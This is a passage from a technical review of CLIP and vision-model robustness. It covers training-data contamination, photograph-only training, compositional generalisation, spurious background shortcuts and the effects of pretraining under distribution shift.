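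Another paper from the same month seems to point the other way. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that vision and language models represent the world in persistently different ways. They compared a vision model's ratings of how similar two pictures are with a language model's ratings of how similar their captions are. The ratings differed about three times as much as those from two models of the same kind. Ratings from CLIP's own image and text encoders differed almost as much, even though CLIP is trained to align them.

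Analogy tests gave a similar result. If a model represents concepts in a regular way, taking the vector for "Paris", subtracting "France" and adding "UK" should give a vector close to "London". The right answer was among the top ten in more than 75% of cases for text models, but in fewer than 45% for vision models, where the vector for each concept was averaged over several photographs. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since a photograph contains details that no caption mentions, and many facts about countries are not visible in photographs. They expect the difference to persist in larger models.

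A model can have a good visual feature for a concept and still often fail to name it if it hasn't been trained to match that feature to the right word. Gideoni and colleagues used captioned pictures to connect an image backbone trained on ImageNet labels to a language model, but removed some concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from those pictures. Both the backbone and the language model had already learned these concepts, but the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the captioned pictures included them.

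The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Gjølbye and colleagues found that some related words are neighbours, which requires only partial agreement with language. Even their best vision models shared just 12–14% of each word's ten nearest neighbours with text models. Gideoni and colleagues reject full agreement but accept that partial agreement is likely. The inputs also differ. A printed "berlin" may have appeared beside "germany" in many training pictures, whereas a photograph of a street in Berlin may not show which country it is in. The similarity comparison in *Persistent Representational Misalignment* used two small DINOv3 models, and Gjølbye and colleagues also found no word meaning at that size. Both models learned from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they agree with each other unusually well, which may make the gap to language look larger than it is.

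Running the largest DINOv3 models on the analogies, once with photographs and once with printed words, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the input. Training a similar model on images without visible text would show whether DINOv3's word meanings depend on text in the training images.

### What would settle the disagreement over captions

The findings on robustness are compatible if varied pictures and descriptive captions have different effects. Varied pictures would give a network features for drawings and unusual objects, with or without text, and descriptive captions would make the zero-shot classifier less reliant on shortcuts. Poor captions would add little, as in ImageNet-Captions, and linear probes would hide most of what good captions add, as in the experiment with ten million pictures. The evidence for the role of varied pictures is considerably stronger, because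 it includes backbones trained from scratch on millions of pictures, while the evidence for captions comes mainly from simplified models and small experiments.

A decisive experiment would train three backbones on the same large, varied set of images, one with no text, one with the original web text and one with detailed descriptions. It would then test each on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, using both a linear probe and a classifier made from text. An image-only backbone can also be given a text-based classifier. DINOv3's developers did this by freezing the backbone, adding two layers on top, and training those layers with a new text encoder to match images with captions. If Fang and colleagues are right, all three backbones should lie on about the same line. If Xue and colleagues are right, the backbone trained on detailed descriptions should lie above the others, but only when its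 classifier is made from text.

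## Whether pretrained models handle domains absent from their training data

The argument for pretraining depends on CLIP's features carrying over to domains the model has not seen. High accuracy on sketches is poor evidence of this if the training data contained millions of sketches.

Training data may contain near-duplicates of test images, such as the same drawing of a cow with a slightly different crop. Even without near-duplicates, it may contain many other drawings in the same style, which is domain contamination. Near-duplicates are fairly easy to find and delete, but removing domain contamination requires classifying every training image by style.

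### Removing the pictures most like the test set

LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity by the cosine between two pictures' CLIP image vectors. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training picture was not very similar, and up to 69% of those whose closest training picture was almost identical.

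To measure how much CLIP depends on such pictures, they made LAION as dissimilar to the test set as ImageNet is. For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar still:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

They added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, a version of LAION without near-duplicates, and trained a new CLIP model on the data left after pruning. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

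| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

A typical ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. The pruned CLIP model classified 44.8% correctly, so it kept most of its lead over such models.

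But this pruning removed only close matches to the test pictures, so other pictures in the same styles remained. If the test set had a sketch of a dog, close matches to it disappeared from LAION, while sketches of other animals and objects stayed. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim to have tested an unseen domain. In their later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the remaining renditions. After pruning against all six test sets, renditions made up at least 6.4% of the remaining data, or 11 to 12 million pictures, compared with 7.9% of LAION-200M before pruning. By this count, the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that CLIP doesn't need close copies of the test pictures, but it doesn't show how CLIP would do on a style it had never seen.

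### Training on photographs alone

To test whether pretrained models handle domains absent from their training data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built LAION-Natural, a web-scale training set of only photographs. One of them sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. When two others relabelled 3,000 of these, the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

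The team then trained classifiers to apply the same distinction to all 200 million pictures. To find photographs, they used a fine-tuned CLIP image encoder, with the confidence threshold set so that 98% of the validation pictures it accepted were photographs. This strict threshold missed more than half of the true photographs but still yielded 57 million pictures, which became LAION-Natural. A second classifier, equally strict, picked out 16 million renditions, which became LAION-Rendition. On a separate test set, 95% of the pictures accepted as photographs were photographs, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some drawings. If anything, these would slightly improve the performance on renditions of a model trained on it.

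The test sets needed cleaning too. The team labelled 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures by hand and found 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous pictures, such as tattoos on a clearly visible arm or back. Keeping only the pictures that the classifier labelled as renditions with high confidence reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847.

The table compares CLIP models of the same type, each trained from scratch on a different set of 57 million pictures. It shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

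| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural (photographs only) | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web pictures from LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained on LAION-Natural, which contains no renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs, so a generally worse training set doesn't explain the drop. The same model scored 22.0% on the original rendition test sets, about four points higher than on the cleaned ones, because the original sets contained stray photographs.

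Effective robustness shows a similar pattern. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the model trained on LAION-Natural came much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained ResNets than the other CLIP models did. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it was as robust as CLIP models trained on unfiltered web pictures. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's lead on renditions, but not its lead on photographs of household objects from odd angles. LAION may well contain many such photographs too, and the filtering that produced LAION-Natural did not remove them.

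Training on photographs alone taught the model something about drawings, since 17.8% is far above chance, which is below 1% on all these test sets. However, the researchers did not match the objects shown in LAION-Natural with those in LAION-Rendition, so some of the benefit of renditions could come from a different mixture of objects rather than from the style.

### How many renditions a model needs

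Replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried other proportions at several sizes to find the best balance between the two kinds of test. They give the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text but between 1:1 and 3:1 in the figure caption, so only 1:1 is consistent with both.

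They also added renditions step by step to a fixed set of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so what a model learns from photographs is useful for renditions once it has seen some. But adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs, so photographs are an inefficient way to learn about renditions.

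### Learning one style from others

LAION-Natural contains a single domain, whereas domain generalisation methods usually train on several. A model that has seen paintings and clip art might handle sketches without having seen any. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller but more tightly controlled training sets.

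The base training set combined ImageNet-Captions, a set of Flickr photographs with their original text, with photographs from DomainNet. Other training sets added different combinations of DomainNet's other domains, with simple captions such as "a sketch depicting a penguin" or "an image of a penguin". Fifteen of DomainNet's 345 classes, including penguin, pizza and traffic light, served as test classes. Every training set included photographs of these classes. Each model then had to classify pictures of them in one particular style, choosing among all 345 class names.

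The four training mixtures differed in whether they included styles other than the test style and whether they included test-style pictures of the remaining 330 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. For comparison, the last row shows the accuracy of models that had also trained on test-style pictures of the 15 test classes.

| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
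|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and all other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and the test style (330 classes) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, all other styles and the test style (330 classes) | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, plus the test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

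Training on other styles, without any DomainNet sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, a little over two-fifths of the way to the maximum of 44.3%. Accuracy then rose gradually as the researchers added sketches of the test classes, and reached the maximum only when they had added all the available ones.

Variety in the training data made no difference for paintings, perhaps because they already closely resemble photographs. A model seems to cope with a new style mainly when it has trained on a similar one. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and quick drawings added little or slightly reduced it. Sketches helped most with clip art.

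The benefit of adding other styles also depends on how many non-photographs the base data already contains. CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web pictures, includes many sketches and clip-art pictures. With CC12M as the base, the supposedly photograph-only model classified 48.3% of the test sketches correctly, and adding other styles raised this only to 51.2%.

### Why some exposure to a style can fail to help

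Surprisingly, the third and fourth rows of the table show that seeing sketches of 330 other things did not help a model recognise a new sketched subject, such as a penguin. Adding those sketches to photographs left accuracy unchanged, and adding them to the varied mixture lowered it from 30.1% to 28.1%. The losses are small, and the varied mixture lost nothing on clip art and paintings, but accuracy did not improve in any style.

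Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were using a picture's style as a shortcut for ruling out classes. Every sketch in this training data shows one of the 330 classes, and none shows a penguin, so a model that fits the data well should avoid the name "penguin" for any sketch, even if the shape looks right.

They tested this by replacing the training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects outside the 345 classes, so that the sketch style did not favour any of the 345 class names over the others. Accuracy on the sketched test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the varied mixture, and from 19.2% to 27.1% with photographs only. When they used both sets of sketches and gradually removed the overlapping classes, accuracy rose fairly steadily. Classifiers trained on labels had the same weakness, scoring 22.2% with overlapping classes and 30.1% without.

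Training on a style helps a model recognise new objects in that style, but the model's bias towards familiar answers can cancel the benefit. Zero-shot models are meant to work with any list of class names, and their makers can't predict which names a user will supply.

With CC12M as the base and the other styles included, adding sketches of the 330 classes no longer reduced accuracy (51.7% with them, 51.2% without). The probable reason is again contamination, because CC12M already contains sketches of many things outside the 330 classes. Without the other styles, adding sketches of the 330 classes still lowered accuracy, from 48.3% to 41.7%.

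### The failure on quick drawings

The clearest failure was on quick drawings (crude line doodles). The model trained on the varied mixture and on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 test classes. It had learned to recognise doodles of particular things without connecting them to images of the same things in other styles.

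The captions seemed a likely cause of the low accuracy, because half of them named the style. A model could match "a doodle of a penguin" to a picture partly by recognising a doodle, and doodles did form a separate cluster among the image vectors. When Kempf and colleagues removed all mention of style from the captions, the doodles' vectors moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the test classes fell further, to 0.7%.

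They then compared the earlier layers of this second model across styles in two ways. First, they averaged the internal vectors for each class in each style and checked whether the same classes were similar to each other in different styles. Second, they traced the circuit for each class in each style, meaning the neurons with the largest effect on the answer and the strongest connections leading into them. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.268 for the remaining styles. The internal vectors for doodles also differed the most.

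Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model must share intermediate features and circuits between styles, not just final vectors, to generalise. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation that depends heavily on one style. Infographics had the second-lowest circuit similarity, at 0.246, and gained little from other styles, which is consistent with the explanation. Paintings, at 0.266, were close to sketches, at 0.273, yet gained nothing. The researchers did not test whether forcing a network to share circuits would enable it to recognise the doodles. The circuits may be separate because the network learned nothing from doodles that it could reuse.

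### CLIP compared with classifiers trained on labels

Kempf and colleagues repeated the main experiments with ResNet-50 classifiers trained on class labels. In the main text, they compare the models by effective robustness and describe CLIP as consistently better. But in the raw accuracies in the appendix, when the test style was absent from training and the other styles were present, the label-trained classifiers were ahead on four of the five styles: clip art (30.8% against 27.4%), infographics (14.5% against 13.6%), paintings (35.7% against 33.8%) and quick drawings (10.1% against 4.8%). CLIP was ahead only on sketches (30.1% against 27.4%). Several of these differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

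CLIP's advantage was clearer when the models had seen the test style with the other 330 classes. With the varied mixture, CLIP classified 28.1% of the sketches correctly, compared with 22.2% for the label-trained classifier. This could mean label training is more prone to the bias towards familiar classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's lead, but only the Flickr photographs had real captions, and the DomainNet captions contained little beyond the class name. For a style absent from training, these results give no clear reason to prefer captions to labels, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that the choice of training pictures matters much more.

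### How often a concept appears

Training data has to cover the objects in the test images as well as the drawing style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much zero-shot performance depends on how often those objects appear in the training data. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the object in the picture. They repeated this for training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs and compared the counts with the zero-shot performance of ten CLIP models.

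Average accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

If $b$ were 10 points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 10 points of accuracy, and the next 10 points would take 9,000 more examples. The same pattern appeared in retrieval tasks, where the model finds the picture that goes with a caption or the caption that goes with a picture.

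Models may be more accurate on common objects only because the training data contains more near-copies of the test images for those objects. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on LAION-200M without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Its accuracy was much lower, but it still rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data. The same relationship appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

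More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in every training set. The 290 rarest, which included eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, make up a test set of 130,000 pictures called "Let It Wag!". The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

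Frequency was not assigned at random, so this is a correlation. A rare snake is probably harder to tell from its relatives than a pizza is from other food, which would lower accuracy however many examples the model had seen. The counts also don't record image style, so they can't show whether a model that has learned to recognise tropical kingbirds from photographs would recognise one in a drawing.

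### Coverage or recombination

These results are consistent with two explanations of CLIP's success. CLIP's web training data may cover almost everything in the usual tests, in which case CLIP fails on images unlike those in the data. Alternatively, CLIP may learn objects and styles separately and combine them, an ability called compositional generalisation. It could then recognise a sketched dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

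The second reading would explain why pruning did so little damage. The pruned LAION still had photographs of every class and millions of drawings of other things, which Kempf and colleagues compare to their experiment with sketches of classes outside the test list. Photographs alone reached 19.5%, the best mixture without sketches of the test classes reached 36.9%, and including those sketches gave 44.3%. Recombination therefore made up most, but not all, of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%.

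More direct evidence comes from Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. From two standard retrieval tests, they kept only the examples whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all in the same training pair. CLIP models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for the picture that fits a caption, and slightly worse when searching for the caption that fits a picture. The geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies predicted performance well, so the rarest object in a picture limits the result.

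This test may be easier than it sounds, because a model can often find the right picture by recognising only one or two objects. In a scene with five objects, four may also have appeared together many times in the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues studied only combinations of objects because their method could not reliably detect styles. They expect the result may extend to other combinations, such as an object and its background, but did not test this.

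A mathematical result describes what recombination requires of the features. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider pictures described by several concepts, such as animal and style, each with two possible values. They require that a linear classifier trained on a permitted subset of the combinations gets every combination right, and that its predicted probabilities don't depend on which permitted subset it saw. They prove that, with standard gradient training, the vector of each picture must then be a sum of one part per concept:

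$$z = u_{\text{animal}} + u_{\text{style}}$$

The change from cow to camel must also be at right angles to the change from photograph to drawing. Features with this structure are enough for such generalisation.

The invented two-feature backbone from earlier has this structure. A photographed cow is (1, 3), which is (1, 0) for the cow plus (0, 3) for the photograph. Suppose a classifier trains on photographed cows, photographed camels and drawn cows. The widest-margin boundary between cows and camels depends only on the first feature, so a classifier that uses it also correctly labels a drawn camel, (−1, −3). It could still fail if drawing an animal also changed the first feature.

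Real models only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues measured how much of the variation in image vectors can be explained by a sum of separate parts. The sum explained 40–60% for CLIP, the related model SigLIP and the DINO models, which train without captions, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models for which it explained more were also more accurate on combinations that the linear classifier had not seen. But the backbones may have seen similar combinations in their own large training datasets, so the experiment tests how the features are organised rather than how the models handle a domain absent from all their training data.

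The variety of combinations in the training data seems to matter more than the number of images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found this in controlled experiments reported in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), and *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same for image generators. With a fixed number of training images, more distinct combinations helped the generators produce new ones, while more examples of the same combinations helped less.

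Microscope images, which general web models handle poorly, support both readings. *MicroCLIP* (2026) describes a CLIP-type model trained on images of cells to name both the structure shown and the cell line, a population of cells grown in a laboratory. It scored 98.5% on familiar combinations, 67.7% on new combinations of familiar structures and cell lines, and 34.1% on cell lines absent from its training. The best general-purpose model scored 5.1% on the new combinations. Recombination therefore worked reasonably well, though far from perfectly, but only in the model trained on cell images.

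The evidence favours a mixture of the two readings. CLIP can recognise an object in a style that it was not shown in during training, but only if the training data included the object and either that style or a similar one. This is a weaker claim than the premise that CLIP's features carry over to unseen domains in general.

### Whether larger training sets would change the result

The training sets in these experiments are small by current standards. LAION-Natural has 57 million pictures, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million and later models have used billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that more photographs would not change their conclusion. They trained models on 4 million to 57 million photographs, and at every size, accuracy on most cleaned rendition sets was about 40% of that of a model trained on the same number of random web pictures. Kempf and colleagues found broadly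 similar trends with base sets of about half a million to 10 million pictures.

The ratio stayed constant over a fourteenfold increase, which is decent evidence, but it could still change at a much larger scale. Both teams used small image encoders, and larger CLIP models did relatively better on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!". Absolute accuracy could also rise a lot while the ratio stays the same. If a larger web-trained model classified 90% of renditions correctly, a model trained only on photographs would reach 36% at the same ratio, about the level of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R.

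There are enough pictures for a larger test. The strict filter kept 28% of LAION-200M as photographs, so at the same rate a web collection of 2 billion pictures would yield over 500 million photographs, more than the number of pictures CLIP originally trained on. Testing many separate styles at that scale would be harder. Kempf and colleagues suggest extending the filter from photographs and renditions to individual styles, but say they lack the computing power to train on the result. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* instead argues that, because of domain contamination, researchers should evaluate models such as CLIP on harder and more varied data, to approximate the unfamiliar pictures these models would encounter in use.

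## Which kinds of shift pretraining does and does not help with

Broad pretraining data helps a model recognise drawings, but most practitioners then fine-tune the model on data for their own task, which can introduce new shortcuts. A CLIP model pretrained on many images of cows on beaches could still learn to associate cows with grass when fine-tuned on a few thousand farm photographs.

### Poor extrapolation and biased data

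*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why models fail under distribution shift. A model may extrapolate badly to pictures unlike any in its task data, such as night photographs when the task data contains only daylight ones. It may also rely on a shortcut learned from biased task data, and so fail even when the test pictures contain nothing new. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with biased data.

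The argument for this rule starts from logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ by minimising

$$L(w) = \sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\, w^\top x_i}\right)$$

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\eta \sum_i \frac{y_i\, x_i}{1+e^{\,y_i w^\top x_i}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a weighted sum of the training inputs $x_i$. If those inputs all lie in a subspace $W$, because some features never vary in the training data, then no step can move the weights in a direction at right angles to $W$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss has a minimum, training from initial weights $w_0$ ends at

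$$\hat w = w^* + P_{\perp} w_0$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and $P_{\perp} w_0$ is the part of the initial weights at right angles to $W$. For any input in $W$, that part contributes nothing, so the initial weights do not affect the prediction.

The cow and camel model from earlier illustrates this if we add a third feature that is 1 for a drawn cow, −1 for a drawn camel and 0 for every photograph. The other two features, shape and ground colour, are 0 for drawings. With enough photographs, training sets their weights to 2 and 2.94, whatever they were at the start, but never changes the third weight. The classifier therefore gets every drawing right if pretraining made that weight positive, and every drawing wrong if a random start made it negative. Either way, it recognises only 32% of cows photographed on sand.

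The theorem treats the features as fixed, but pretraining a deep network also changes them. A sharper shape feature would reduce the harm from the shortcut, as the earlier calculation showed. It would also raise accuracy on ordinary test data, so the model could become more accurate on shifted pictures without gaining effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure effective robustness, so their rule doesn't mean pretraining is useless when the task data is biased.

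### Tests on artificial and real shifts

They first tested the rule with four changes to ImageNet. Two biased the training data but added nothing new at test time. In one, half the training pictures had a colour tint specific to their class, while the other half and all the test pictures had random tints. In the other, 500 classes were rare in training but common in testing. The remaining two changes appeared only at test time. One tinted the pictures and the other turned them upside down.

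Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared a baseline Vision Transformer, trained from scratch, with two pretrained transformers, one of them CLIP. They fine-tuned all the pretrained models' weights on the modified ImageNet. The pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness to the biased tint and the change in class frequencies, but substantial effective robustness to the new tint and the upside-down pictures.

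In one exception, pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training pictures had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted pictures were then so rare that they were almost new to the model, and that a pretrained model can learn more from a few examples.

Real shifts usually mix novelty and bias, so they split three of the ImageNet test sets by how much each picture resembled ImageNet. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model to tell ImageNet pictures from pictures in the shifted set, and used its output to estimate

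$$\frac{p_{\text{ImageNet}}(x)}{p_{\text{shifted}}(x)}$$

A picture counted as familiar if this ratio was at least 0.2 and as novel otherwise.

| Test set | Familiar pictures | Novel pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

They then compared 55 pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with a baseline of 78 models trained on ImageNet alone. On sketches and renditions, the pretrained models' average effective robustness was much higher for the novel pictures than for the familiar ones. The novel pictures were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained after the researchers reweighted the novel pictures to match the difficulty of the familiar ones.

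On ImageNetV2, none of the 55 models had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and some were pretrained on sets of 2 billion captioned images. Pretraining helped little on either half of ImageNetV2.

The evidence from familiar sketches is weak because there are only 162 of them, so the sampling error on a model's accuracy can reach about four points. In ImageNetV2, the classifier labelled 81% of the pictures novel, yet the novel and familiar pictures are hard to tell apart by eye. The classifier may have picked up traces of how the pictures were collected that have little to do with recognising objects. The artificial shifts are a cleaner test because the researchers knew exactly what was new.

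### Fine-tuning on 64 pictures

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the task data could be small and narrow as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA's blond-hair task, where a model can use gender as a shortcut because 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond.

They took 32 pictures of women and used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. They discarded any changes outside the hair to keep everything else the same. The originals and the edited copies made a training set of 64 pictures in which only hair colour predicted the label.

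A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures had high accuracy and high effective robustness, here measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the unbiased pictures were also robust, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining also helped the model apply what it had learned from women to men, who were absent from the 64 pictures.

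This result relied on more than 64 pictures. The researchers chose training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited pictures, which someone with only 64 pictures could not do. The researchers also knew in advance which shortcut to remove, while engineers often don't know this.

### CLIP's own shortcuts

A zero-shot CLIP model isn't trained on task data, so it can't pick up biases from it, but its web training data may also contain biases. To find them, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. The dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. Each animal has one group of photographs with a common background and another with a less common background. Across all animals,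 these groups contain 7,174 and 5,926 photographs respectively.

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested was less accurate when animals appeared against uncommon backgrounds. One model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. The classifiers trained on ImageNet were also less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, but their accuracy usually fell less. The researchers conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these background shortcuts.

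That conclusion depends on how Wang and colleagues chose the groups. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, then ran a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on every photograph. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest the "hard" group. CounterAnimal is therefore biased against CLIP, much as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50. They did this deliberately to expose CLIP's shortcuts, but it makes the comparison with ImageNet models unfair.

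The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models that have similar accuracy on the common backgrounds, except in the first row, where no close match exists. In the model names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the patch width in pixels. DataComp and DFN are heavily filtered web datasets. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| CLIP model and its data | Common | Uncommon | ImageNet model | Common | Uncommon |
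|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the groups) | 67.1 | 37.0 | AlexNet | 59.6 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.4 | 64.2 | ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN | 85.0 | 70.6 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 |

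The CLIP model used to choose the groups does worst by far, scoring below even AlexNet on the uncommon backgrounds. A CLIP model with the same architecture but different training data is about 7 points behind its ImageNet counterpart, and the other CLIP models in the table are 0 to 4 points behind. This is weak evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do, because the test was selected against CLIP and the ImageNet models had trained on labelled photographs of these same animals. However, accuracy also drops in CLIP models that were not used to choose the groups, which is good evidence that CLIP also relies on backgrounds.

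Larger models and better-filtered data generally reduced the drop, but more web data did not reliably do so. The drop was 16.5 points for a ViT-B/16 trained on OpenAI's 400 million images and 20.0 points for one trained on LAION's 2 billion.

Reliance on the background cannot be the only cause of the drop. The animal's outline changes along with the background, since a vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to isolate the animal from its surroundings, the gap between the groups stayed almost the same for two strong CLIP models, at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species.

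Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, avoids the selection problem because its makers did not use CLIP's errors to build it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The 70.1% is below the 74.9% that a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached on its worst group, even though CLIP had never trained on the biased pictures. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual cues, but much worse at handling text inside pictures and ambiguous words such as "crane".

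### Why captions may not prevent shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can learn a shortcut, which seems to contradict Xue and colleagues' theorems in favour of captions. The two results differ mainly in the assumed size of the shortcut feature.

In the two-feature model, contrastive training with descriptive captions gave the score $2x + 0.9\,s$ and 71% accuracy for animals on the unusual ground. If the ground fills more of the picture, so that its feature doubles in size in both the pictures and the captions, the score becomes $2x + 3.6\,s$ and this accuracy falls to 21%. The best classifier for the labels still gets 32%, because it can reduce a feature's weight to compensate for its size. Captions therefore help in this model when the animal varies more than the ground, and hurt when the ground feature is more than about 1.8 times its original size.

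Wang and colleagues' theorem covers a similar case. If the shortcut almost always matches the label in training and the core feature has the same noise as in this example, a shortcut feature 1.5 times as large is enough to make the model wrong about half the time when the shortcut does not match the label.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned CLIP models on nine classes of objects with coloured backgrounds, where 80% of the pictures in each class had the same background colour. They then tested the models on pictures where the link between class and colour was broken. Models fine-tuned with CLIP's contrastive loss were no more robust to this change than models fine-tuned on labels in the ordinary way, even when the captions named the background colour. The researchers added this bias to the task data themselves, so the result supports Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule more directly than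 it explains the errors on vultures.

### Noise and the normalisation constants

CLIP's features can also fail under changes that don't affect an object's shape, background or style. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel. They report that CLIP's Vision Transformers are more vulnerable to this noise than transformers pretrained on labels.

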